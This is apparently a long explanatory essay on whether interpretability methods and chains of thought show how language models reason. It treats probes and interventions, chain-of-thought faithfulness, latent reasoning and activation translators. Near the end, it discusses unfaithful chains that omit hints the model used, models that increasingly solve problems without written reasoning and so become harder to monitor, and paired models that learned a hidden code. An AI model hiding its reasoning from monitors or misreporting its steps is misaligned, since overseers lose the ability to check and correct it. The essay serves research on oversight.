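Nobody would propose that rule as an explanation of a real model, but the same thing can happen with a plausible algorithm. To add 27 and 64, children learn to add 7 and 4, write down 1 and carry 1 to the tens. A published benchmark for interpretability methods suggests that language models may do the same, with an intermediate variable that records whether to carry. If so, replacing that variable's value in 27 + 64 with its value from 18 + 11, which needs no carrying, should change the answer from 91 to 81.

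Plain rotations had failed to find a carry variable in Llama 3.1 8B, which solves about 99 percent of these addition problems. Sutter and colleagues' more flexible map controlled the tens digit almost perfectly at layer 20. Someone who looked only at the intervention's accuracy would probably have concluded that Llama carries the one.

They then trained the same kind of map to make the difference between carrying and not carrying change the answer by some other amount, from 1 to 9. Every version reached at least 96.6 percent accuracy. With a change of 7, for example, patching from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should give 84. No sensible method of addition has a step like that, so the success with 10 is weak evidence that Llama has a carrying step at that point.

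A geometric check supports the same conclusion. The map picks out a plane in the activation space. The researchers moved the activations of test problems to points across this plane and recorded how the answers changed. Ordinary problems lay in a region where the answer stayed the same, and problems with carrying were separated from those without it along one diagonal. To raise or lower the answer by 10, the researchers had to move the activations along the other diagonal, out of that region.

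For comparison, they mapped a genuine feature, subject-verb agreement in number. Sentences with plural subjects already lay in the region that produces plural verbs, so the direction that separated them from sentences with singular subjects could also steer the verb. The location of ordinary inputs is more informative than the right angle between the diagonals, because unrelated directions need not be perpendicular.

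Sutter and colleagues also removed the plane from Llama's activations and let the model continue. Accuracy fell from 99.1 percent to 98.8 percent. Removing random planes gave an average of 99.12 percent, with a spread of 0.13. If every digit is equally likely, 45 of the 100 possible pairs of final digits require carrying, so a model that could no longer carry should fail on nearly half of the problems. The drop of only 0.3 percentage points is therefore strong evidence that Llama doesn't depend on this plane to carry.

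This result isn't conclusive, because language models can compensate for a missing part. Components that normally do little may take over, or the model may have a second route to the same answer. The drop was also slightly larger than the spread among random planes, so the plane may contribute a little. Even if this feature is a parasite, Llama might still represent carrying in some form that a linear map can't find.

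Makelov and colleagues recommended searching in the residual stream, where no signal can bypass the patch. This doesn't protect against parasite features, which Sutter and colleagues found in the residual stream. The experiment that altered Othello-GPT's representation of the board is less vulnerable to this problem. The researchers trained its probes only to read the board, not to change the moves, so the probes could have included an unrelated steering direction only by coincidence.

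Using DAS to test the question about Dallas would require an extra control. The search could combine a direction that separates Californian cities from Texan ones with a direction that favours "Sacramento" over "Austin", and the patch would then work even in a model that had memorised the state capital for every city. As a control, a researcher could train a second map to turn the same difference between cities into a wrong answer, such as "Boise". If the second map worked just as well, the patch that produced "Sacramento" would be little evidence of an intermediate step.

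## Can one network be read as running many different algorithms?

With an alignment map that could produce "Boise" as easily as "Sacramento", several algorithms would fit the same network. Philosophers of mind have worried about a more extreme possibility, that any object can be described as running any program. Hilary Putnam offered a proof of something close to this in 1988, and much of the current argument about networks already appears in the replies to it.

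### Putnam's rock

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out Putnam's argument. A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a fixed list of states and a rule for which state follows which. One simple automaton alternates between states A and B. A rock's exact physical state keeps changing, if only because radiation reaches it, and never repeats. Between 12:00 and 12:07, the rock passes through states we can call s₁ to s₇. If we define a as "s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇" and b as "s₂, s₄ or s₆", the rock goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, just as the automaton does. This works for any automaton without inputs, because we can write down the sequence of states it would go through and assign the rock's states to them in order. John Searle similarly argued that his wall could count as running the word processor WordStar.

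Chalmers replies that running a program also depends on what would have happened in other circumstances. State b followed state a on this occasion, but if the sun had come out at 12:03, the rock might have entered a state on neither list. The automaton may also have rules for states it didn't visit during those seven minutes, and nothing in the rock corresponds to them. Putnam matched only a single run of the automaton, which Chalmers calls a trace. Bishop, in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends only the weaker claim that any such system implements the trace of an automaton over a finite time. Even if he is right, a claim about an algorithm goes beyond a trace because it also covers inputs nobody has tried.

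Chalmers shows that requiring the right responses to other inputs still isn't enough. Suppose one machine outputs 0 for any number it receives, and another checks whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 anyway. Suppose the first machine also has a record of every input it has received and a dial with different settings. Each possible record can be matched to the state the second machine would be in after those inputs, and the dial settings can be matched to any states left over. The first machine then counts as testing for primes under the definition so far.

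Chalmers therefore also requires the algorithm's state to have several components, each located in its own region of the physical system. The regions must affect one another as the algorithm specifies, whatever combination of values they start from. A fake implementation with three components could meet this requirement only by storing all three values in each component, which would triple its size at every step. After 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as large.

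A system can run more than one algorithm, as any computer with two programs open does. The philosopher Shagrir argues that existing theories of implementation even allow one system to implement different complex automata at the same time. This is harmless if both descriptions are true, but a description is uninformative if it fits every other system too.

### Any network, any algorithm

Interchange interventions apply Chalmers's test by setting one part of a network to a new value and checking the effect. But most researchers have dropped his requirement that each component of the algorithm have its own region of the network. The alignment map they use can recombine the network's units before the intervention.

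Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without limits on this map, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that performs the task. The theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a list, as strings of text can.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
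- The network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network already gives the right answers when nobody intervenes.

The second assumption gives the network something like Chalmers's record of inputs. Suppose a network has memorised the state capital for each city. Its activations reveal which city the question was about, so a sufficiently complicated map can identify Dallas, look up its state, and write "Texas" in one coordinate and "Dallas" in another. When the researcher replaces "Texas" with "California", the coordinates contain "Dallas" and "California", a combination that no ordinary question produces. The map can therefore translate it back into any activations, including some that make the network answer "Sacramento". The network passes the test, although only the map contains the information about which state each city is in.

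Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. In one task, a network with three layers of 16 units received four items and had to classify whether the first two and the last two were both matching pairs or both mismatched pairs. The candidate algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. With maps that only rotate the activations, the algorithm fit the third layer much worse than the earlier ones, which suggests that the two intermediate results are found early in the network. With a map that was itself a neural network, the fit was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where the results were located. The most complicated maps reached an IIA (the share of interventions on which network and algorithm agree) of over 80 percent even when the small network had random weights.

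The other task, the one used with GPT-2, was to complete a sentence with whichever of two names has appeared only once. The algorithm determines the order in which the names appear, then uses it to pick the name. Sutter and colleagues tried to match this algorithm to Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. Only the two larger models learn the task, yet randomly initialised models of every size matched the algorithm with an IIA of 100 percent. The fully trained versions of the two smallest models matched it less well than their random versions did. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map gave a nearly perfect match both before training and throughout it.

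The theorem doesn't cover these random models, because they can't do the task. The experiments are therefore more damaging than the proof in one respect, since a researcher could have reported finding an algorithm for predicting names in a model that couldn't predict them.

The results also have limits. Rotations came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained version of the largest Pythia model, and their success during training roughly followed the model's own performance. In the task with four items, an algorithm that copies the first item and does everything else in one step stayed near 50 percent, about chance, with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their maps were too small, because the first item did seem to be identifiable from the network's activations. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, not that it can be found from a limited number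 of examples or that a map found this way would work on new inputs. When the researchers tested a map for the sentence task on names it had not been trained on, the IIA was low.

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. There is evidence that networks store some information in ways that a rotation can't isolate, so a researcher who allows only rotations may miss part of what a network does. But if she allows any map, she will find whatever algorithm she looks for.

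### Counting the explanations of a small network

Rival explanations can also arise without complicated maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough for a computer to check the candidate explanations one by one. In their main example, a network with two hidden layers of three units each learned XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

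They first found 85 circuits, parts of the network that still give the right answers when everything else is removed. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to label every unit with a logical operation, such as "and" or "or", that fitted its activations. They found an average of 536 labelings per circuit, or more than 45,000 in all. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two formulas for XOR and searching for groups of units that matched the formulas' intermediate steps under intervention. They found 159 matches with perfect IIA, including some for each formula.

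The larger total exaggerates the disagreement. In another network trained on XOR, Méloux and colleagues list 24 readings of a single circuit. Four of these differ only in the operation attributed to the output unit, which receives signals from two units, R and S. The four operations are "not R", "S", "S but not R" and "if R then S". On every ordinary input, exactly one of R and S is on, so all four operations give the same result. Forcing both units on and then both off should distinguish the four readings. The 159 matches are more worrying, because they had already passed tests of this kind.

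The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. As the hidden layers went from two units to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. These figures leave out networks for which the search found nothing. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one perfect match. But networks that had to learn several logical functions at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four functions, presumably because they had less spare capacity. A language model has far more units than these networks but also has to learn far more, so it isn't obvious which effect would be stronger.

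Méloux and colleagues tested one larger network, which distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 circuits in its last few layers. This is modest evidence about larger networks, since those layers were about as small as the XOR networks.

### Two routes to one answer

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reduces the problem to an example you can work out by hand. The input X is either 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy X, and the output is "A or B", so it always equals X.

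To find the circuit responsible, a researcher sets the units outside a candidate circuit to 0 and checks whether the output is still right. Keeping only A gives "A or 0", and keeping only B gives "0 or B", both of which equal X. Keeping both leaves the network unchanged. So {A}, {B} and {A, B} all pass, and only the empty circuit fails, since its output is always 0.

Preferring the simplest explanation would not decide between {A} and {B}, because they are equally simple. Swapping the names of the two units would leave the network exactly the same, so no rule that treats the units alike can choose between them. Preferring simplicity would also rule out {A, B}, the only circuit that includes everything the network does.

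She can settle the matter by setting the units directly. If X is 0 and she sets A to 1, the network outputs 1. Someone who thinks the circuit is {B} would expect 0, because they consider A irrelevant.

| | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, A set to 1 | X = 0, B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit {A} | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit {B} | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit {A, B} | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

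In statistics, a question is identifiable if the evidence singles out one answer, ignoring differences that don't matter. The question about the circuit is not identifiable from the first two columns alone, which support only the claim that either unit is sufficient. Adding the last two columns makes it identifiable. Further tests of this kind can only shrink the set of explanations that fit perfectly, but in a large network nobody knows in advance which tests will distinguish between them.

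A language model could easily have two routes to "Austin", one that goes through Texas and one that links Dallas directly to the answer. A researcher who disabled the first would still get "Austin" and might conclude that the model had memorised it, whereas disabling the second instead might lead her to conclude that the model reasoned in two steps. Both conclusions would be partly right, because the model has both routes.

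### Two accounts of how a network combines shuffles

Researchers have also disagreed in this way about a real network. Two teams trained the same kind of network, with one hidden layer, on the same task, and published different accounts of the algorithm it learned. The network receives two shuffles of five cards and has to name the single shuffle equivalent to doing one after the other. There are 120 possible shuffles, which form what mathematicians call a group.

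Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explained the network with representation theory, which replaces each shuffle with a matrix so that performing two shuffles corresponds to multiplying their matrices. On their account, the network looks up the matrices for shuffles a and b, multiplies them, and gives every possible answer c the score

score of c = trace(matrix of a × matrix of b × inverse of the matrix of c)

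The trace is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. If c is the right answer, the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, found no sign that the network multiplies matrices, apart from the trivial case of tracking whether a shuffle is odd or even. On their account, the units sort shuffles into cosets, here sets such as "all shuffles that move the bottom card to the top". A unit can do this if the five positions are numbered 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. It takes the number of the position where the first shuffle puts the bottom card and subtracts the number of the position from which the second shuffle takes its top card. If these are the same position, the difference is 0 and the bottom card ends up on top. If the first shuffle puts the card in the second position and the second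 shuffle takes its top card from the fourth, the difference is 2 − (−2) = 4, and the unit's activity rules out that the card ends up on top. Twenty-five facts of this kind, one for each pairing of a card with a final position, are enough to identify the combined shuffle.

Much of the evidence for the representation account also fits the coset account. For example, Chughtai and colleagues found that the network's scores were correlated with traces, but Stander and colleagues proved that counting shared cosets would also produce this correlation. One experiment, however, favoured the coset account. The network's units replace negative sums with zero, so a negative sum gives the same output as a match. If the coset account is right, the network should do better with units that turn −4 into 4. Stander and colleagues made this change in 128 trained networks without retraining them. Accuracy remained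 perfect, and the average error measure fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to about 4 × 10⁻¹³, which they say the representation account does not predict.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found a structure that both groups had missed. The network learns a small set of vectors, and the matrices from representation theory rearrange those vectors among themselves. In a network for shuffling four cards, one such set forms the corners of a tetrahedron. On this account, both groups had described part of the same mechanism.

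Wu and colleagues tested explanations by turning them into proofs. They wrote a program that takes a network's weights and an explanation, and returns an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. A wrong explanation can produce a weak guarantee but not a false one. Trying every pair of shuffles would give the exact accuracy without any explanation, so a good explanation has to provide a strong guarantee with less computation. Their own explanation guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 percent for 45 percent of the networks, in a third of the time needed to try every pair. For the other networks, either the explanation is incomplete or the proof method is too cautious. With only the two earlier explanations, they could not get a useful guarantee. The coset account therefore left out much of what makes the network accurate, even though it had passed a striking experimental test.

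### What should restrict the choice?

Allowing only linear maps, such as rotations, excludes the maps that the theorem relies on. It is a sensible default because the results with rotations closely followed the largest Pythia model's progress in training. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to take this as evidence that networks store information linearly, but they say they can't justify the inference formally. But rotations sometimes gave an IIA higher than the model's own accuracy, so even they may have learned part of the task. They can also join unrelated directions, as they did in the rule about men and women.

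Simplicity can't settle the choice between {A} and {B}, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that anyone should dismiss an entirely different explanation because it has one more unit. Simplicity is more useful for judging the map. The full claim behind "this untrained model runs the algorithm" is that the model runs it when read through an eight-layer neural network trained for the purpose. If the map counts as part of the explanation, the explanation is far more complicated than the algorithm it attributes to the model.

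Testing on new inputs exposed the map that had learned particular names. A map should have to pass such a test, but passing would not show that the network, rather than the map, computes the answer, because a map that had learned the whole task would also succeed on new names. Failures can also be informative. Li and colleagues studied a language model that judged whether "(A and B) or C" was true. They point out that "(A or C) and (B or C)" always gives the same answer by different steps. Their first hypothesis had failed mainly where "A and B" was true, so they added "A and B" as a separate step, which only the first formula contains, and found a nearly perfect match for it elsewhere in the network.

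The last candidate is purpose. Méloux and colleagues note that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. In the example with two routes, someone who wants a smaller network that does the same job can keep A and discard B, but someone who wants to stop the behaviour needs to know about both, because disabling A alone would change nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that researchers are free to choose their purpose, but that once they have fixed which questions an explanation must answer, which explanations they will consider and how they will measure errors, the network determines which explanations are best.

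The claim that a network reasons is about the network's own steps, so a loose mapping between the network and an algorithm can't establish it, even if the mapping is useful. Suppose a researcher's evidence about Dallas fits both a direct link to the answer and a route through Texas. She has not yet shown that the model reasons, however well the route through Texas predicts its answers. She should report both explanations and look for an intervention where they predict different results.

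## Do a model's intermediate steps show how it reached its answer?

Language models can supply evidence that an XOR network can't, because they can write out their steps. Asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a model might write "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin" before it answers. Researchers call such text a chain of thought. It looks like a record of two-step reasoning, but a model with a memorised link from Dallas to Austin could write the same sentence. There are three things to ask about it:

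- Does writing the text help the model to answer correctly?
- Does it matter what the text means, or would other text help as much?
- Is the text faithful, meaning that it describes the process that produced the answer?

Writing out intermediate steps usually helps a model reach the right answer. In 2022 researchers found that language models did better on simple logic and mathematics problems when told to "think step by step", and since 2024 companies have trained reasoning models to write such text without being asked. It is harder to tell whether the model's answer depends on the steps it wrote, and whether those steps include everything that influenced the answer. These two questions can have different answers. A model might depend on a sentence it wrote about Texas and still leave out something else that influenced it, such as a hint in the question.

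The usual training method doesn't reward faithfulness directly. The model writes a chain of thought and an answer, a program checks the answer, and training makes the whole text more likely if the answer was right. Pavel Izmailov, who works at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that he doubted this method would produce faithful chains.

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, want researchers to stop calling the text "reasoning" or "thinking". They suggest that it works like an addition to the prompt. For a task T, there may be some extra text E such that

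P(correct answer given T and E) > P(correct answer given T alone)

and training teaches the model to produce such text. E doesn't have to make sense to a person. Kambhampati compared it to mumbling to yourself to jog your memory. But the formula is equally true of a perfectly faithful chain of thought, so the argument depends on experiments.

### Dots in place of words

A chain of thought could help a model in two ways. The model can build on what it has written, and each extra token gives it more activations to compute with before it answers. Replacing the words with dots leaves only the extra activations.

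Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained a small model with 34 million weights to decide whether any three two-digit codes in a list add up to zero in each digit, ignoring tens. The codes 75, 22 and 13 qualify, because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both end in 0. The model did poorly when it had to answer at once, but it was always right when a row of dots came before its answer. At each dot it could add one pair of codes and then check whether a third completed the total. On a related task of matching pairs, it reached 94 percent with dots.

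The model learned to use the dots only when its training also included solutions that listed the sums of all the pairs. Solutions in which each step depended on the one before did not teach it to use them. Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, commercial models of the time, did no better on ordinary questions when given dots.

Some larger models do answer more accurately with dots. Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, tested DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, two open models not specially trained to use them. On systems of equations, dots raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 31 to 61 percent and Kimi's from 18 to 36 percent. On questions such as "What is the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana?", DeepSeek improved from 61 to 70 percent. Another large model, Qwen 3, improved slightly on these questions but not on addition.

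So a model doesn't always need meaningful text, but it may still use the meaning when the text has one. Brauer and colleagues looked for the intermediate values of the equations in DeepSeek's activations, using a method that converts the activations at any layer into the tokens they would predict. With dots, the values were spread across them, while with written steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. Some of this was inevitable, because a model that is about to write "35" has to predict "35". But if the model had solved the whole problem before writing the steps, we would expect the later values to appear early too. This is modest evidence that the written steps tracked the computation.

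### Swapping the steps

The best-known evidence that the meaning of intermediate steps doesn't matter comes from models trained to solve mazes. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models with about 380 million weights from scratch to find a path through a 30 × 30 grid. Before giving the path, the models wrote a record of a search by A*, a standard algorithm that explores the most promising squares first. Each line of the record names a square and its estimated costs, so a program can check every step, which it couldn't do if the steps were written in ordinary English.

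The researchers then trained other models on the same mazes and correct paths, but randomly swapped the search records so that each maze was paired with a record from a different maze. Each model learned from 500,000 examples. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 test mazes for which each model found a legal path to the goal.

| Training mazes | Test mazes | Correct records | Swapped records |
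|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | Same kind | 79.9 | 83.3 |
| Without loops | Caves | 0.0 | 11.7 |
| With loops | Same kind | 56.2 | 89.1 |
| With loops | Caves | 62.1 | 95.4 |

A model trained on loop-free mazes without records scored only 10.0 percent on mazes of the same kind. Writing a record therefore helped a great deal, even when the record described another maze. The researchers report largely consistent results from Qwen3 8B, an existing language model, after further training on the mazes.

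This shows that a model can learn to benefit from irrelevant text, perhaps by using it as it would use dots, but not that the models trained on correct records ignored what they wrote. Testing that would require changing a record while such a model was working and seeing whether the path changed. Another result suggests that the content did matter to those models. When the researchers swapped only some of the records in a smaller training set, accuracy fell at first and recovered only as the proportion of swapped records grew. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that models need consistent records more than correct ones, but we would also expect accuracy to fall if models were using the correct records and the swapped ones misled them.

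The models trained on correct records sometimes found a legal path after writing an invalid record. On mazes like those in training, 97.7 percent of correct answers came with a valid record when the maze had no loops, and 81.1 percent did when it had loops. These shares are high, given that a record can run to thousands of tokens and a single mistake makes it invalid. In a separate test on problems longer than any in training, the share fell to 51.8 percent.

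The researchers also gave the models further training that rewarded only correct paths, much as companies train reasoning models. For mazes with loops, accuracy rose from 56.2 to 89.1 percent, but the share of correct answers with a valid record fell from 81.1 to 43.4 percent. Both figures rose for mazes without loops. Rewarding correct answers can make the written steps less reliable, but it doesn't always.

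### Steps with little effect

In real chains of thought, researchers can measure how much each step affects the answer. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, slightly changed the numbers in one step, made the model answer immediately afterwards, and recorded how far its confidence in its original answer moved. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too. Then

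score = ½ × (size of change with earlier steps intact + size of change with earlier steps altered)

Suppose changing a step lowers the model's confidence from 0.95 to 0.94 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.40 to 0.10 when they are altered. The score is the average of the two drops, ½ × (0.01 + 0.30) = 0.155.

The study covered eleven models. On MATH, a standard collection of mathematics problems, nearly 60 percent of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less, as did about 35 percent of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30 percent of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. When the researchers deleted the lowest-scoring half of Nemotron's steps and asked for the answer again, the model kept most of its accuracy. Some low-scoring steps were checks. In one example, a model wrote a correct check but still gave the wrong answer that followed from the altered numbers before the check.

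The low-scoring steps that Zhao and colleagues call "decorative" may still matter, because the model has to answer straight after the step, so the score leaves out anything the step would have led it to write later. For example, setting up the right equation may hardly change the model's confidence in an answer that is still ten lines away. This could partly explain why later steps tended to score higher. Deleting steps has a similar weakness, because the model wrote the remaining steps with the deleted ones in its context.

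*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) describes a simpler test, which cuts off the chain of thought after each sentence and asks the model for an answer. If the answer stops changing before the chain ends, the model probably settled on it before writing the rest. The paper notes that this doesn't show whether the text is faithful, since an explanation written after a decision can still be accurate.

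### Contradictory answers and hidden hints

Experiments can also show that the reasons given in a chain of thought aren't what produced the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of ordinary questions that can't have the same answer. One pair asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, an Argentine salt flat, and whether the salt flat is south of the river. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no to the first question, explaining that India is in the Northern Hemisphere. It usually answered no to the second as well, and in one response it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Something other than the stated argument seems to have led the model to answer no.

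The researchers tested 15 models on 4,834 pairs, with ten responses to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched a general bias towards yes or no on that type of question. The rate was 13.49 percent for GPT-4o-mini, 1.84 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 0.37 percent for the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 and 0.14 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote an extended chain of thought first, two pairs (0.04 percent) counted as unfaithful.

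Another possible explanation is that the order of the names might change which facts a model recalls, in which case the chain could be an accurate record of bad recall. Arcuschin and colleagues think this is less likely, partly because probes could detect some of the leaning before the model began to write. They also say consistent answers don't prove that a chain is faithful.

Models do much worse in experiments with hints. Researchers add a hint to a question, such as a remark that an expert favours answer C. They then count how often the chain of thought mentions the hint in cases where it changed the model's answer. Brauer and colleagues cite work by Chen and colleagues in which the rate at which reasoning models mentioned the hints they had used was often below 20 percent.

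The two kinds of experiment calculate their rates from different totals. Suppose a hint changes the answers to 100 of 1,000 questions and the chain mentions it in 15 of those cases. Then 85 percent of the chains that should have mentioned the hint left it out, but these are only 8.5 percent of all chains. Arcuschin and colleagues divide by all the pairs, including the many where no bias decided the answer. Their test also misses any bias too weak to produce a large contradiction. In hint experiments, researchers know what changed the answer because they put it there. But hints are unusually easy to use without writing anything down, so neither rate measures how often chains of thought are faithful in general.

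### Newer models

Sébastien Bubeck blames Apple's results on a training quirk that he says models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have. His reply concerns accuracy on puzzles, so even if he is right, it doesn't show that newer models write faithful chains. He also told Quanta Magazine that anyone could look at the chain of thought behind the unit distance proof, but OpenAI released only a summary that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another model. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all withhold the raw chains, so outsiders can't run most of these tests on the companies' best models.

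Defenders of chains of thought often make a more modest claim than Bubeck's. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that reading them is an imperfect but promising way to catch a model that intends to misbehave. Even an incomplete record can help, especially if the task is too hard for the model to do without writing, because a model that has to write down its plan has less opportunity to hide it.

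However, models need to write out their reasoning for fewer tasks than they once did. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a study of how well models solve problems without written steps. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, GPT-6 Astra solved problems this way that would take a strong mathematics student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

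The question about Dallas is well within these limits. A current model that writes "Dallas is in Texas" may well have been able to answer without writing it, so the sentence is weak evidence of how the model reached its answer. If a model can't complete a long proof without writing out the steps, that is better evidence that the steps contributed.

### Reasoning without text

Some experimental models, called latent reasoning models, replace the chain of thought with activations. Before answering, such a model feeds its last activations back in for several rounds, called latent thoughts, instead of turning them into a token each time. Researchers have found patterns in these thoughts that look like reasoning. A model called Coconut had to follow links such as "every A is a B" to a conclusion, and its latent thoughts seemed to represent several possible routes at first and fewer later. Another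 model, CODI, solved arithmetic problems, and its latent thoughts seemed to contain intermediate results.

*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) compared Coconut and CODI with controls, mostly using GPT-2 Small. The main control was trained in the same stages as Coconut, but it used fixed tokens learned in training instead of feeding activations back. It showed the same narrowing of routes. On arithmetic, its thought positions matched intermediate results more often than CODI's did, although it solved fewer problems. A version of Coconut trained in a disrupted order showed the opposite pattern on the linking task but still answered 96 percent of the questions correctly.

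The researchers then removed the latent thoughts, or the fixed tokens, when testing the models. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Model | Links, with thoughts | Links, without | Arithmetic, with thoughts | Arithmetic, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| Fixed tokens | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |

Coconut's apparent search therefore occurred on a task where it didn't need its latent thoughts. On arithmetic, both latent reasoning models did much worse without them. Some of that drop may have occurred because the models were not used to running without latent thoughts, since the version with disrupted training improved from 30.8 to 39.1 percent without them.

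The control with fixed tokens shows that the pattern doesn't depend on feeding activations back. Coconut might still be searching, because the control also solves the linking task and might be searching too. We could use the control as a null model for search only if we knew that it doesn't search.

### Translating activations into words

If models write down less of what they compute, researchers need another way to find out what they are computing. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two language models as a pair. The verbalizer describes a set of activations in words, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activations from that description. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that nobody can check a description directly, because nobody knows what the activations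 encode, so the researchers judge it by how accurately the reconstructor rebuilds the activations.

A description can be false even when it allows a good reconstruction. Suppose a model's activations contain "Dallas" and "capital" but nothing about the state. The verbalizer has learned American geography, so it might write "working out that Dallas is in Texas". The reconstructor could recover "Dallas" from this without using the rest. A reader would then credit the original model with a step that only the verbalizer took. The risk is greater than with a probe, because the verbalizer starts out with the link between city and state.

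The training method adds to this risk because it starts with Claude's guesses about what a model might be thinking. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested the effect of changing these guesses on Qwen2.5-7B. The translations were fairly robust to irrelevant statements. But when the guesses were entirely implausible, 99.3 percent of the verbalizer's statements were implausible too, and the trained pair still rebuilt the activations nearly as well as pairs that had started from plausible guesses. The two models had apparently learned to use absurd sentences as a code. Readers would notice absurd sentences but might miss false ones that sound sensible, and the reconstruction score might not reveal them either.

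Brauer and colleagues tested for a similar problem in their work on dots. They converted the activations at the dots into a list of 50 candidate tokens and asked a language model to pick out the intermediate values, which it did correctly 82 to 94 percent of the time. The language model might have computed the values itself, so they also gave it lists with the correct values removed. These controls indicated that its success depended on finding the values in the list. Natural language autoencoders are harder to test this way because nobody has a list of the correct thoughts to remove.

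Translations can still be useful as leads. Anthropic's researchers used them to find training data that had made an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answer English questions in other languages. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that AI agents with the tool did better than those without it at investigating a model deliberately trained to misbehave. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the method, notes that editing a translation changed the model's output in some examples, which is causal evidence for those cases. It adds that translations can contain false claims and vary with the layer.

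Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate a model's activations into text. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that this translation was proving easier than fully explaining a network's mechanisms, but that the tools were not yet reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

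## When is there good evidence that a network reasons?

Someone who knows how easily probes and interventions can mislead may start to reject every claim that a network reasons, and so make the opposite error, under-attribution. Millière and Rathkopf describe two forms of this error. In "auxiliary oversight", a researcher concludes from a failed test that a model lacks an ability, although something else caused the failure. In "mechanistic chauvinism", a researcher accepts that the model succeeds but dismisses its method because people use a different one.

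### Failures with other causes

Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank tested whether language models can tell that "Every child has studied" is grammatical and "Every child have studied" is not. They asked models which sentence was better, and separately compared the probabilities that the models assigned to the two sentences. The models often did better on the second test. Hu and Frank concluded that the explicit question makes an extra demand, since the model has to report a judgement about grammar as well as distinguish the sentences. Failing the explicit question therefore doesn't show that a model is insensitive to grammar, though it still matters to anyone who wants a model to correct essays on request.

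Language models also caught up with people on nested sentences, such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty", once Andrew Lampinen gave them a few examples to match the people's training. They did so even on sentences with deeper nesting than researchers had tried on people. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning*, warn that a model may simply copy superficial patterns from such examples. People can also pick up patterns from training and feedback, so this objection doesn't favour either side.

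The dispute over letter-string analogies is harder to settle. In one such puzzle, ABC changes to ABE, so MNO should change to MNQ, because the last letter moves two places. Taylor Webb and colleagues reported that language models matched or beat the average person on puzzles like this. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then used scrambled alphabets. If the alphabet begins X, L, W, J, M, the same rule changes XLW to XLM. The models did worse, and Lewis and Mitchell took this as evidence that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy.

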